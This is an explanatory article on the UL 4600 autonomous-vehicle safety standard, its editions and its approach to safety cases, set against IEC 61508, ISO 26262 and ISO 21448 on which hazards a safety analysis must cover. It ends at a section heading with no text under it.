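# UL 4600 and the hazards an autonomous product must answer for

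## What UL 4600 is and the terms it uses

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving cars and trucks. A company that follows it must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Most of the standard covers what that argument must address.

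UL 4600 requires a developer to consider hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, whether they come from a fault, from the car's normal behaviour or from its surroundings. For example, a developer might prepare a driverless car only for sun and rain because it serves a city where snow almost never falls. If unforecast snow then covers the lane markings, the car could slide into a pedestrian even though its sensors, computers and brakes work as intended and its software runs as written. Safety engineers disagree about whether the developer's safety work should have dealt with that injury, and under which standard, but UL 4600 requires it to.

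### Origins and editions

Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that consumers know for its product safety certifications, published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. Berman (2020) reported in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that the 281-page document was the car industry's first standard devoted to fully autonomous vehicles. The organisation's standards body is now called UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE).

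Berman traces the project to a talk on 26 April 2018 by Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, an autonomous-systems safety company. A month earlier, an Uber prototype had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. After the talk, Deborah Prince, a standards manager at Underwriters Laboratories, began talking to Wagner about writing a standard. Philip Koopman, Edge Case's chief technology officer and an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. In 2019 Koopman, Ferrell, Fratrik and Wagner proposed a standard that would set the scope of one overarching safety case, with an external assessment to capture lessons and keep the process transparent. Developers would update the safety case, and the standard's maintainers would update the standard, as the technology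 changed and they gained experience.

A Standards Technical Panel, rather than Koopman and his colleagues, decided the final text. The panel proposed content, reviewed the proposals and voted on them until it reached consensus, according to the press release from Underwriters Laboratories (2020). Its 31 members included people from Uber, Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. The panel is now called Technical Committee 4600. Anyone may propose a change to the standard at any time. Under the publisher's procedures (ULSE, 2025), every proposal, comment and vote goes through a single website, and a comment there can serve as the technical justification for a vote against a proposal.

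The second edition appeared on 15 March 2022. It revised the requirements for safety cases, hazard logs, sensors and object tracking, according to ULSE's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. It also added a requirement that an occupant or authorised operator can get out safely on demand, without conditions, according to *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A separate panel had been drafting a companion standard for trucks, UL 4600-2. Its members decided that automated trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one, and ULSE merged the two panels.

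The third edition, dated March 2023, brought trucks into UL 4600, largely by adding trucking examples, according to ULSE's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The edition also added material on what happens after a crash, including the hazard that part of the vehicle switches on while people are attending to the scene.

No fourth edition appears to have followed. ANSI's catalogue lists the third edition as the most recent, and UL 4600 is not on UL's list of new editions and revisions issued between February and mid-October 2026. But the committee is working on a revision. Staff from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) attend its meetings, and CPSC posts the agendas. The notice for April 2025, CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed the scope of the safety case and further entries for the standard's checklists as discussion topics.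 A year later, the agenda in CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included an annex with an example safety case.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Koopman told Berman that "we're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product. Every safety case has three parts, which training slides from Edge Case Research (2020) describe in plain terms. The claims define what "safe" means, the argument explains why anyone should think the product is safe, and the evidence is the data. A very small safety case might run as follows.

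- Claim: the car avoids pedestrians in its path.
- Argument: it detects them, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot steer around them.
- Evidence: measured rates of missed pedestrians, and the results of steering and braking trials.

The steering and stopping steps come from an example in ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023); the rest is illustration. Even at this size, the format shows what the argument depends on. The car can't steer around or stop for a pedestrian it hasn't detected, so a reviewer would begin with the first step and ask which pedestrians the car misses and whether the trials included any of them. In a full safety case, "the car detects pedestrians" becomes a separate claim with its own argument and evidence, and is broken down into narrower claims until data can settle them. The top-level claim is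 something like the one Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, gave for his own company, that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads.

UL 4600 gives the developer a great deal of room to define "safe enough". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions used in several standards. In UL 4600, a product is safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to define safety and then argue that the product meets that definition. Risk has its usual meaning, the probability of a bad event combined with its severity, but the bad event is a "loss", which covers anything from damage to property or the environment to the death of a person. The developer has to judge the risk of the whole product, and UL 4600 highly recommends adding up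 the risks from separate hazards to do so.

Each clause comes with a list of prompt elements, which are matters that the safety case must consider, to keep developers from overlooking things. Koopman described them to Berman as a comprehensive list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The standard grades each one as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. When people balked at the length, Koopman answered that a developer only has to deal with the entries that matter for its product. The scope text in ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive and leaves design teams to add anything else relevant to their product.

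### The item and its operating conditions

UL 4600 uses the word "item" where most people would say "vehicle" or "system". An item is the product plus every service, process and piece of infrastructure that its safety relies on. If a robotaxi depends on a remote help desk, a map supplier and a maintenance depot to stay safe, all three are part of the item, and the safety case has to cover them.

Koopman and Widen describe an incident in San Francisco that shows why the wider word matters. A group of robotaxis stopped in the street, reportedly because concert crowds elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile phone network. Inspecting the cars alone would have revealed very little. Once the phone network counts as part of the item, the developer should have considered that it could become overloaded, or fail in an earthquake.

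A safety case also needs limits on the conditions it covers. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), and they include the road types, weather and speeds that developers design a system to handle. Developers use the ODD to choose scenarios for simulation and hazard analysis, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes. Koopman wrote in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that an ODD involves much more than the line on a map and obvious weather conditions that people tend to picture. He gave the example of Canton Avenue, which is less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh and is unofficially the steepest street in the world. Part of it is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A developer who defined the ODD by drawing a circle around the city centre could include Canton Avenue without noticing.

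Koopman also uses snow as an example. In *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), he described an ODD that includes fair weather and rain but excludes snow and ice, because the cars will work in a place where snow is very infrequent. That is a reasonable way to limit a design, but snow can still fall there, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits from the ODD as inevitable for any vehicle in an open environment. When a vehicle leaves its ODD, it has to bring itself to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling over to a safe place. A driverless car has no human driver to make that decision, so somebody has to design it in, and a safety case that covered only operation inside the ODD would leave it out.

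### Goals rather than tests

UL 4600 is a goal-based standard, which means it specifies what the developer must show but leaves the design and method to the developer. Its treatment of perception, the part of the software that works out what is around the car, is typical. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examines the version the panel voted on, which requires the developer to support a claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include the rates of false negatives (real objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that aren't there), and the developer may add other relevant measurements. The developer also decides how to run the tests and how to argue that a given rate is low enough.

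A prescriptive clause on the same subject would specify both the test and the result needed to pass it. For example, using invented figures, it might require the car to detect an adult in dark clothing at 60 metres in 99 out of 100 night-time trials. The US already has rules of this kind in the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which Koopman and Widen describe as a set of specific tests for specific safety features, mainly those of conventional cars.

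The prescriptive clause is much easier to check, but whoever writes it has to know the right test in advance. In 2020 nobody did, because the industry had not settled on a technology or a testing regime for self-driving cars. Berman gives this as the reason for choosing a flexible standard. A goal-based clause can still apply after the sensors change, but somebody has to read the argument and judge whether it is good.

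UL 4600 still makes some things compulsory, such as keeping a hazard log. According to the description of the first edition in ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), a developer may use any reasonable method to list the hazards in that log. The same description presents the standard as a set of criteria for assessing a safety case rather than a step-by-step process, so developers don't have to work in the order of its clauses.

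UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, according to the publisher's own summary, UL's *Intent and key principles*. It prescribes no road test and mandates no technology, so a developer may leave out lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars carry, if the safety case is sound without it. The standard does not cover the ethics of deciding to release a product, and it requires a plan for information security but goes into little detail. These descriptions come from the publisher and its partners, who had an interest in reassuring manufacturers, but *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from an outside developer, similarly describes the standard as goal-based, technology-agnostic and explicitly non-prescriptive about the overall design process.

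### Neighbouring standards, and AI models

Three older standards form the background to UL 4600. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. ISO 26262 applies functional safety to road vehicles and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, from an incomplete specification or a technical limit such as the range of a sensor.

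A developer may use any of these inside a UL 4600 safety case, but UL does not require it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 paper, proposes using ISO 26262 for malfunctions, ISO 21448 for functions that work correctly but inadequately, and UL 4600 for the overall safety case. Some engineers object to covering every kind of hazard in one document, and would limit functional safety to malfunctions and leave the rest to other disciplines. Koopman and Widen argue that even UL 4600 defines safety too narrowly.

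All of these standards assume a product with a defined job. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. The same model may draft letters in one product and answer medical questions in another, and its developer may never see either. That makes it hard to name the "stated use and environment" that a safety case calls for, and such a model has no obvious equivalent of an ODD. UL 4600 does not claim to cover these models. The third edition's scope is vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode, a narrower wording than the first edition's, and ULSE is developing a separate standard for AI-based products, UL 3115. CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026) gives 9 June 2026 as the date of its committee's kickoff meeting. UL 4600's approach could still be applied beyond its scope, since a structured argument supported by evidence is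 not specific to vehicles.

The two questions are which causes of harm a safety case must cover, and whether the answer also applies to general-purpose AI models, whose developers cannot say in advance where people will use them or for what.

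## The view that functional safety should deal only with malfunctions

Engineers who would limit functional safety to malfunctions accept that a car can hurt people even when every part works properly. They object to making one discipline responsible for every hazard.

Engineers at a company that makes brake controllers can ask what happens if the controller fails to brake, brakes too weakly, or brakes without a command. That list is short because every entry is a departure from something the specification already describes. The engineers can trace each entry back to possible causes, such as a broken wire or a coding mistake. They can estimate how often the wire will break, and create the fault on a test bench to see what the controller does. The question of whether a car could hurt anyone is much harder to finish answering, because it depends on the weather, the road, the map and what other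 people do, and an engineer can always think of one more situation.

Limiting functional safety to malfunctions also makes responsibility clearer. A supplier can promise in a contract that its controller meets the carmaker's specification, but it can't sensibly promise that the specification is good. Assessing malfunctions also takes different skills from assessing performance. Someone who calculates failure rates for circuits may not know whether a camera can detect a cyclist at dusk. If another standard covers the camera's performance, leaving it out of functional safety doesn't put the cyclist at greater risk.

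The whole case depends on that last condition. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 show how the division works in practice, and they don't all set the boundary in the same place.

### IEC 61508: any hazard, but a limited task

Unlike ISO 26262, which was adapted from it, IEC 61508 defines a hazard without reference to malfunctions. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the relevant text of the 2010 edition, which defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm includes injury and damage to health, property or the environment.

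The clause on hazard analysis is just as broad. Developers must determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action. They must include human factors and pay particular attention to abnormal or infrequent modes of operation. According to a note, they should also consider whether a safety function could create a new hazard by switching on.

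The limit comes from the definition of functional safety. IEC 61508 uses the term "equipment under control" for the machinery or plant that does the useful work. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* explains that functional safety covers only the part of that equipment's overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk-reduction measures functioning correctly.

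In an example from the cybersecurity chapter, the equipment under control is a chemical reactor. The reaction gives off heat, so letting in too much of the reactants can raise the temperature to a dangerous level. A separate electronic system reads the temperature and, if it climbs too high, performs a safety function by shutting off the inflow and opening vents to reduce the pressure.

The reactor might overheat because a valve sticks, because an operator enters the wrong feed rate, or because a delivery of chemicals is more concentrated than usual. Only the stuck valve is a fault, but the hazard analysis should identify all three, and the shutdown system has to work whichever of them happens. Heat-resistant insulation might protect against the same hazard. *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, a basic guide to the standard, counts such insulation as safety but not as functional safety, because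 it performs no function. According to the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, mechanical pressure relief valves can also provide part of the risk reduction, alongside the electronic systems that are IEC 61508's main subject.

Limiting functional safety to malfunctions allows rigorous analysis. Suppose a reactor overheats once a year, and its shutdown system and relief valve each fail on one occasion in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail during the same overheating about once in 10,000 years. An assessor can check each number separately and look for anything that would make both fail at once, such as a blockage in a shared pipe.

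But the calculation also depends on how often the reactor overheats, which has nothing to do with how well the shutdown system works. The cybersecurity chapter describes a reactor that should overheat no more than once a year, until an attacker makes it overheat daily. With the same invented figures, both protections would then fail together about every 27 years, although neither has become less reliable. IEC 61508 therefore only partly supports the malfunction-only view. It concentrates on making protective systems work, but it also calls for looking for every foreseeable reason that people might need them.

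### ISO 26262: malfunction in the definition of hazard

ISO 26262 changed the definition. Koopman and Widen's chain of terms from harm to safety runs roughly as follows.

- Harm is physical injury or damage to people.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or unintended behaviour, of an item with respect to its design intent.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.
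- A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a situation the vehicle may be in.
- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that people would judge unacceptable in the context, by society's moral standards.
- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.

The standard's definition of "harm" no longer includes damage to property or the environment. More importantly, a danger no longer counts as a hazard unless it involves a malfunction, however likely it is to kill someone.

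In ISO 26262, "malfunction" includes unintended behavior even when no component has broken. Suppose a programmer misunderstands a requirement, and the car brakes whenever it passes under a bridge. The computer runs the code correctly, but nobody intended the car to do that, so ISO 26262 covers it. If the designers deliberately set the cruise control to follow half a second behind the car in front, the car follows too closely but isn't malfunctioning, because it does what they intended. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) likewise describes the older standard as assuming that the intended functionality is safe.

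The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) deliberately excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when they work, even where dedicated performance standards exist. Its examples included brakes and adaptive cruise control. The second edition (ISO, 2018) keeps this exclusion. An engineer applying ISO 26262 therefore asks whether the brakes could fail, and looks elsewhere to find out whether working brakes stop the car soon enough.

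#### Rating a brake failure

For each hazardous event, engineers rate severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter. Controllability is whether the driver could react in time to avoid the harm, and C3 is the worst class. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. ASIL D requires the most rigorous development, and an event below A needs only ordinary quality management.

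Suppose a software defect stops the brakes responding as a car approaches stationary traffic on a fast road. A team might rate the event like this:

- Severity is S3, because the crash could easily be fatal.
- Exposure is E4, because drivers come up behind slow or stationary traffic on almost every trip.
- Controllability is C3, because few drivers could steer clear or stop the car some other way.

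The result is ASIL D. If the defect only made the brakes respond a little weakly, most drivers would press harder, and the team might choose C1. With the other ratings unchanged, the result would be ASIL B. The malfunction-only view works best in cases like this, because two teams that disagree about the brakes can find the rating on which they differ and argue about that.

They may not have good data to settle the argument, though. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), written for the US road safety regulator, compared ISO 26262 with five other standards. It found that the industry's exposure and controllability ratings would benefit from more data from purpose-built experiments, and that "unreasonable risk" needed a precise definition. It also suggested using severity alone for software, as an aviation standard does, because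 software's failure probability is hard to establish. Limiting functional safety to malfunctions makes the analysis easier to organise, but the result can still depend on a team's guess about what drivers will do.

#### Controllability without a driver

In a driverless car, nobody is there to compensate for a malfunction by pressing the brake pedal harder. A cautious team could rate every malfunction C3, but the rating would then no longer distinguish failures the car can handle from those it can't.

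*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* was published in June 2026, and three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The paper proposes two measurements to fill the gap, transferability and predictability. Transferability is the car's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a minimal risk condition in time, without creating new hazards. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the car's actions before they must commit to a response.

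Each measurement has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). Transferability depends on evidence such as fault-injection tests, in which engineers cause failures on purpose and record how often the backup succeeds. Predictability has four components:

- how closely the car's motion matches what people would expect in that setting
- how early its intentions become clear
- whether its signals agree with its movements
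- whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason

The worst component determines the class. The team gets the combined controllability class by starting with the transferability class and adding nothing for P0 or P1, one for P2 and two for P3, up to a maximum of C3. For example, a truck that has a fairly reliable backup (T1) but moves in ways that confuse cyclists in some places (P2) would get C2.

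The paper also distinguishes the backup a developer designed from the backup a car can achieve in a particular place. A car might be able to pull onto the shoulder, but roadworks could block the shoulder, and the car would then have to stop in its lane. If that drops the car from T1 to T2, the developer has to qualify the claim, gather more evidence, or keep the car off such roads.

The paper mostly describes both measurements as extensions, though one passage calls transferability a replacement for controllability. The combined class would appear beside the normal rating as supporting evidence, and the official procedure for setting an ASIL would not change. The formula is only an illustration, and a standards body would have to calibrate it against data before adopting it.

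The proposal also makes the malfunction-only view harder to maintain. Transferability fits that view because it measures what happens after a failure, but a car can confuse cyclists without malfunctioning. In looking for a substitute for the driver's reactions, the paper ends up measuring the car's ordinary behaviour, which ISO 26262 leaves to other standards.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

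ISO 21448 covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It keeps most of ISO 26262's definition of hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, whether or not that behaviour departs from the design intent.

The cause must still be a functional insufficiency, which ISO divides into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the specification. ISO's example is a car that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit. Either type can cause harm only when a triggering condition, some specific feature of the situation, activates it.

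A car might be driving west just before sunset with a camera that works as designed but can't cope with direct sunlight.

1. The road turns towards the low sun. This is the triggering condition.
2. The glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, which has a performance insufficiency.
3. The camera's software reports a clear road. ISO's term for a wrong result from one part of the system is an output insufficiency.
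4. No other sensor corrects the mistake, so the car keeps its speed. The insufficiency has now become hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle.
5. The pedestrian steps out, and the car hits them.

If the car also had a radar that reliably detected the pedestrian, the sequence could stop at the fourth step. The car would then drive on only if both sensors missed the pedestrian, which ISO calls a multiple-point functional insufficiency. Repairing the camera wouldn't help, because it isn't broken. The developer could add a sensor, make the car slow down in glare, or keep it off that road at that hour.

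ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and distinguishes between misuse that causes the hazardous behaviour and misuse that makes it harder to control. Switching on a motorway feature in a city is direct misuse, because the car may then miss a stop sign. Falling asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system is indirect misuse, because the driver won't correct the car if it steers wrongly. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

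A developer can list the ways a brake controller might deviate from its specification, but not everything that can confuse a camera. ISO 21448 therefore calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, and to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What could fall between the standards

ISO 21448 includes a table that assigns causes of harm to different standards. Electronic faults fall under ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms, fall under ISO 21448 itself. Cyberattacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, and injuries caused directly by a technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam, fall under specialised standards. Misuse and the vehicle's surroundings appear under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

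This arrangement deals fairly well with the car that meets unexpected snow. If its designers never specified how it should respond, that is an insufficiency of specification. ISO 21448 also mentions that leaving the ODD may require a fallback. ISO 26262 would not cover the resulting injury, but a company using both standards should account for it.

ISO 21448 also addresses part of an older criticism. Van Eikema Hommes warned that ISO 26262's definition of hazard might not cover unsafe interactions between systems that each perform their intended function. ISO 21448 now includes interactions with other functions, and gives the example of a parking brake coming on while the car is driving itself.

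The boundary is less clear when a product falls short of its own specification. Suppose the specification requires the car to detect pedestrians in low sun, and it misses one. One engineer could call this unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent and treat it under ISO 26262, while another could call it a performance insufficiency and treat it under ISO 21448. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but considers the measures for dealing with them different and complementary. If a company has separate teams for the two standards, they might duplicate the work, or each might assume that the other has done it.

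Machine learning makes the boundary harder to find. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) note that these models learn from data instead of following a formal specification, so what a model has learned may differ from what its designers wanted. They also cite an earlier analysis that found that about 40% of ISO 26262's software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. A brake controller's specification can state the force it should apply for each pedal position, but nobody has defined what a pedestrian looks like as exactly, so it is difficult to decide when a model has malfunctioned.

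Some hazards fall outside both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and need other rules. An airbag that inflates as designed might still hit a small child too hard. ISO 26262 doesn't deal with nominal performance, and ISO 21448 is not intended for established systems such as airbags, which already have trusted test methods. Excluding them is reasonable as long as those methods exist and cover small children. It is less obvious which rules cover property damage. If a driverless car flattens an empty parked motorcycle, UL 4600 would count the damage as a loss, and IEC 61508 would count it as harm. It is not harm as ISO 26262 defines the term, and ISO 21448 takes its vocabulary from ISO 26262.

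Combinations of causes are a more serious problem. Suppose a car can stop two metres short of a pedestrian when glare delays the camera's detection, and also when a fault weakens the brakes but the camera detects the pedestrian on time. The team studying glare and the team studying brake faults might each accept its result, yet a car with both problems could hit the pedestrian. ISO 21448 allows an analyst to include failed parts when describing a scene, so a careful team could find this case. But Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect each other, or to calculate the net risk of the whole system. Someone has to compare the two teams' results, and dividing up the work doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for doing so.

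### New editions and additions

IEC and ISO are both revising their functional safety standards, and the new edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

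The new Part 1 clarifies how AI, human factors and security fit into the scope. However, it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers developers to outside guidance for the rest. The draft of Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for AI as a class of software technology.

Other documents deal with AI and automated driving more directly. In 2024, ISO and IEC jointly published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, and ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. ISO published ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems, in 2025. Each gives developers more guidance, but also one more document to fit together with the others.

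The third edition of ISO 26262 is further from completion. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that it would not appear until 2027, and named AI among the subjects that needed updating. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened 12-week votes on the drafts of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, and Part 10, which contains the guidelines. Both drafts still cover hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and exclude nominal performance.

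## The view behind UL 4600: every hazard belongs in one safety case

Leaving nominal performance out of a standard matters less when a person is driving the car. A driver who sees fire hoses across the street will turn round, even though no engineer wrote a requirement about them. Drivers also put off trips in freezing rain, notice when a traffic light has lost power, and slow down for a man waving his arms beside a wreck. Carmakers could leave these situations out of their safety work because they could count on the driver to handle them.

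A driverless car has nobody on board to compensate for what the engineers left out. UL lists the lack of a human operator to respond to faults among the changes that UL 4600 has to accommodate. Koopman and Widen apply the same reasoning to cars in which nothing has failed. Safety engineers have traditionally judged a system within a defined set of conditions and relied on people to keep it within them, as when a pilot decides not to fly in extreme weather. Without a pilot or driver, the system itself has to stay within those conditions, and the safety case has to show that it can.

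People who hold this view think a developer should cover everything that affects safety in one safety case. When a company divides hazards among several documents, someone has to decide in advance which kinds go where. If nobody thought of a particular kind, it won't appear in any of the documents, and a reviewer could approve each one without noticing. A single safety case could miss it too, but it gives the reviewer one place to look for gaps and makes somebody responsible for the whole vehicle. In ANSI's description of the first edition, the safety case includes essentially all the material necessary for safety assurance.

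Several teams can contribute to a single safety case. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over other standards. He expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, underneath it. A brake specialist would still analyse brake faults in the usual way. Engineers who limit functional safety to malfunctions want that analysis too, so the disagreement with them is narrower than it looks. UL 4600 also requires the developer to show that the specialists' results add up to a safe vehicle and leave out nothing important.

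Looking beyond faults isn't new in safety engineering. IEEE's *Functional Safety Overview* (2022), whose examples include water heaters and lawn mowers, begins a risk assessment by identifying hazards from normal and abnormal use. UL 4600 starts the same way, but for a product whose normal use includes everything a driver used to handle.

### Definitions that start from the loss

Under UL 4600, a product is safe if the remaining risk of loss is acceptable. In Koopman and Widen's summary of its terms, "acceptable" means good enough to achieve the overall item risk set in the safety case, and losses include the injury or death of an animal. None of these definitions mentions a malfunction. Suppose a driverless truck kills a cow on a farm track because its designers deliberately made it brake only for people and vehicles. The truck did what they intended and no person was harmed, so the event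 involves neither the malfunction nor the harm to people in ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. Under UL 4600, the cow's death is a loss, and the developer has to include its probability and severity in the item's risk.

The definitions also apply to the item as a whole. According to Koopman and Widen, car companies usually take hazards one at a time, reduce each until it no longer presents an unreasonable risk, and then regard the vehicle as safe. That wouldn't be enough under UL 4600, where "safe" describes the total risk. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of loss, since some crashes can't be prevented.

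Koopman and Widen's summary has no entry for "hazard", so UL 4600's exact wording for that term remains unconfirmed. Readers can check it in the December 2019 voting version, which UL (2019) released for personal use and which is almost identical to the first edition. That wording may be out of date, because the second edition rewrote much of the terminology section, although Koopman wrote on the blog where he announced *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022) that the intended meanings had not substantively changed. The standard's scope is a better guide to which causes count.

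### Nine matters in scope

UL (2023) lists nine matters that the third edition explicitly covers, lettered (a) to (i). They can be grouped like this:

- Behaviour and environment: (a) operating in places that may lack any orderly structure.
- Data and simulation: (b) inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data; (c) flawed or biased data from tests, field reports and machine-learning training; (d) flawed simulation models.
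- Defects: (e) defects and failures of hardware and software, including those in communications, engineering tools and supporting infrastructure.
- People: (f) whatever people do, or fail to do, that adds to the risk or reduces it.
- Lifecycle: (g) everything from collecting design data to retiring the vehicle, including changes in the world around it.
- The argument itself: (h) credit for following other standards, particularly ISO 26262 and ISO 21448; (i) freedom to combine different standards and kinds of argument.

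Malfunctions come under (e), one of seven entries about where danger might come from. UL 4600 gives them no special status, whereas ISO 26262 requires a malfunction for something to count as a hazard.

#### Behaviour and environment

UL illustrates entry (a) with a farm field used as overflow parking for an event. A driverless car is the first to arrive. The field has no lane markings or positioning beacons, parts of it are unfit for driving or parking, and cows and hay bales are scattered around it. Nobody is there to direct parking. If the developer's ODD includes such a field, the safety case has to address it.

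An engineer looking for malfunctions would struggle to know where to start, because the field has no correct path for the car to depart from. Even with every component working, the car might drive into soft ground or park where the next arrivals can't see it. The developer has to ask what the car would do in the field and who could get hurt.

UL's other main example is a building on fire. Firefighters, victims and onlookers have spilled into the street and are moving about without regard to the normal use of the road. There are hoses on the ground, burning debris, small explosions, damaged pavement and traffic signals without power. Several injured people at the exits are calling for driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. A taxi answering one of these calls would be driving into the fire scene as part of its ordinary job.

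Both examples follow from a default, which UL states in a note, that a developer whose vehicle needs an orderly environment has to disclaim disorderly ones in the safety case. If the safety case doesn't mention farm fields, a reviewer shouldn't assume that the vehicle will never enter one.

#### Data and simulation

Entry (b) covers misleading sensor data whether or not the sensor is broken. Entry (c) covers the data that developers used to build and test the car. Koopman and Widen give the example of a training set with too few people in yellow clothing. The resulting software might not recognise that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person.

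Entry (d) covers mistakes in the evidence for the safety case. Suppose a simulator gives wet asphalt slightly too much grip. The simulated car passes thousands of emergency-braking trials, and the developer cites them to support a claim about stopping distances. The real car then slides further than expected. Its brakes, sensors and software may all match their specifications, because the mistake was in the simulator. When simulation and braking are in the same safety case, a reviewer who doubts the simulator can see which claims depend on it.

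#### Defects, people and lifecycle

Entry (e) covers defects beyond the car itself, including those in the networks it communicates over and the tools engineers used to build it. This follows from the broad meaning of "item", since a fault in a map supplier's computers can endanger a vehicle that relies on its maps.

Entry (f) names occupants, pedestrians, other road users, cargo handlers, maintainers and inspectors. It covers mistakes, omissions and malicious physical acts, such as deliberately damaging a sensor. A mechanic who replaces a windscreen and forgets to recalibrate the camera behind it adds to the risk, as does a passenger who props a door open. People can also reduce risk. If the developer relies on an inspector to catch the uncalibrated camera, the safety case has to identify that contribution. According to ULSE, the third edition added more examples of people who may be at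 the scene of a crash, and ways to make safe a crashed vehicle that has stopped in a dangerous position.

The lifecycle entry covers true claims that become false over time. A new kind of electric scooter might become common in a city two years after a developer finished its tests. The car hasn't changed, but the evidence about how often it fails to detect a rider no longer describes the riders it meets. UL 4600 requires developers to consider changes such as new types of object and new patterns of behaviour, and to use measurements called safety performance indicators to help detect them after release.

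### Where the scope stops

In UL 4600, "every hazard" excludes anything that depends on how well a human drives or supervises the vehicle. UL gives the example of a car that should never hand control to an occupant during a trip but tries to do so with three seconds' warning. The attempt is in scope because the car shouldn't have made it. Whether three seconds is long enough and whether the occupant is a qualified driver are out of scope.

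This is consistent with a standard that assumes there is no driver. But if a robotaxi company has people drive its cars remotely in difficult spots, UL 4600 covers how the car responds to their commands but not whether remote driving is safe overall. The company needs some other way to argue that it is.

UL 4600 also has no detailed requirements for battery design, seat belts, airbags, mechanical dangers such as sharp edges, or most of information security. The safety case still has to account for every relevant hazard in these areas, so the developer has to look elsewhere for detailed guidance. To address the risk that an airbag might strike a small child too hard, for example, a developer would cite compliance with the rules for airbags.

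Even for matters in scope, UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. This partly answers the objection that an engineer can always think of one more situation. Under UL 4600, a developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which doesn't require a complete list of possible situations, though the argument still depends on how much the list has missed.

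### Clauses, prompt elements and the hazard log

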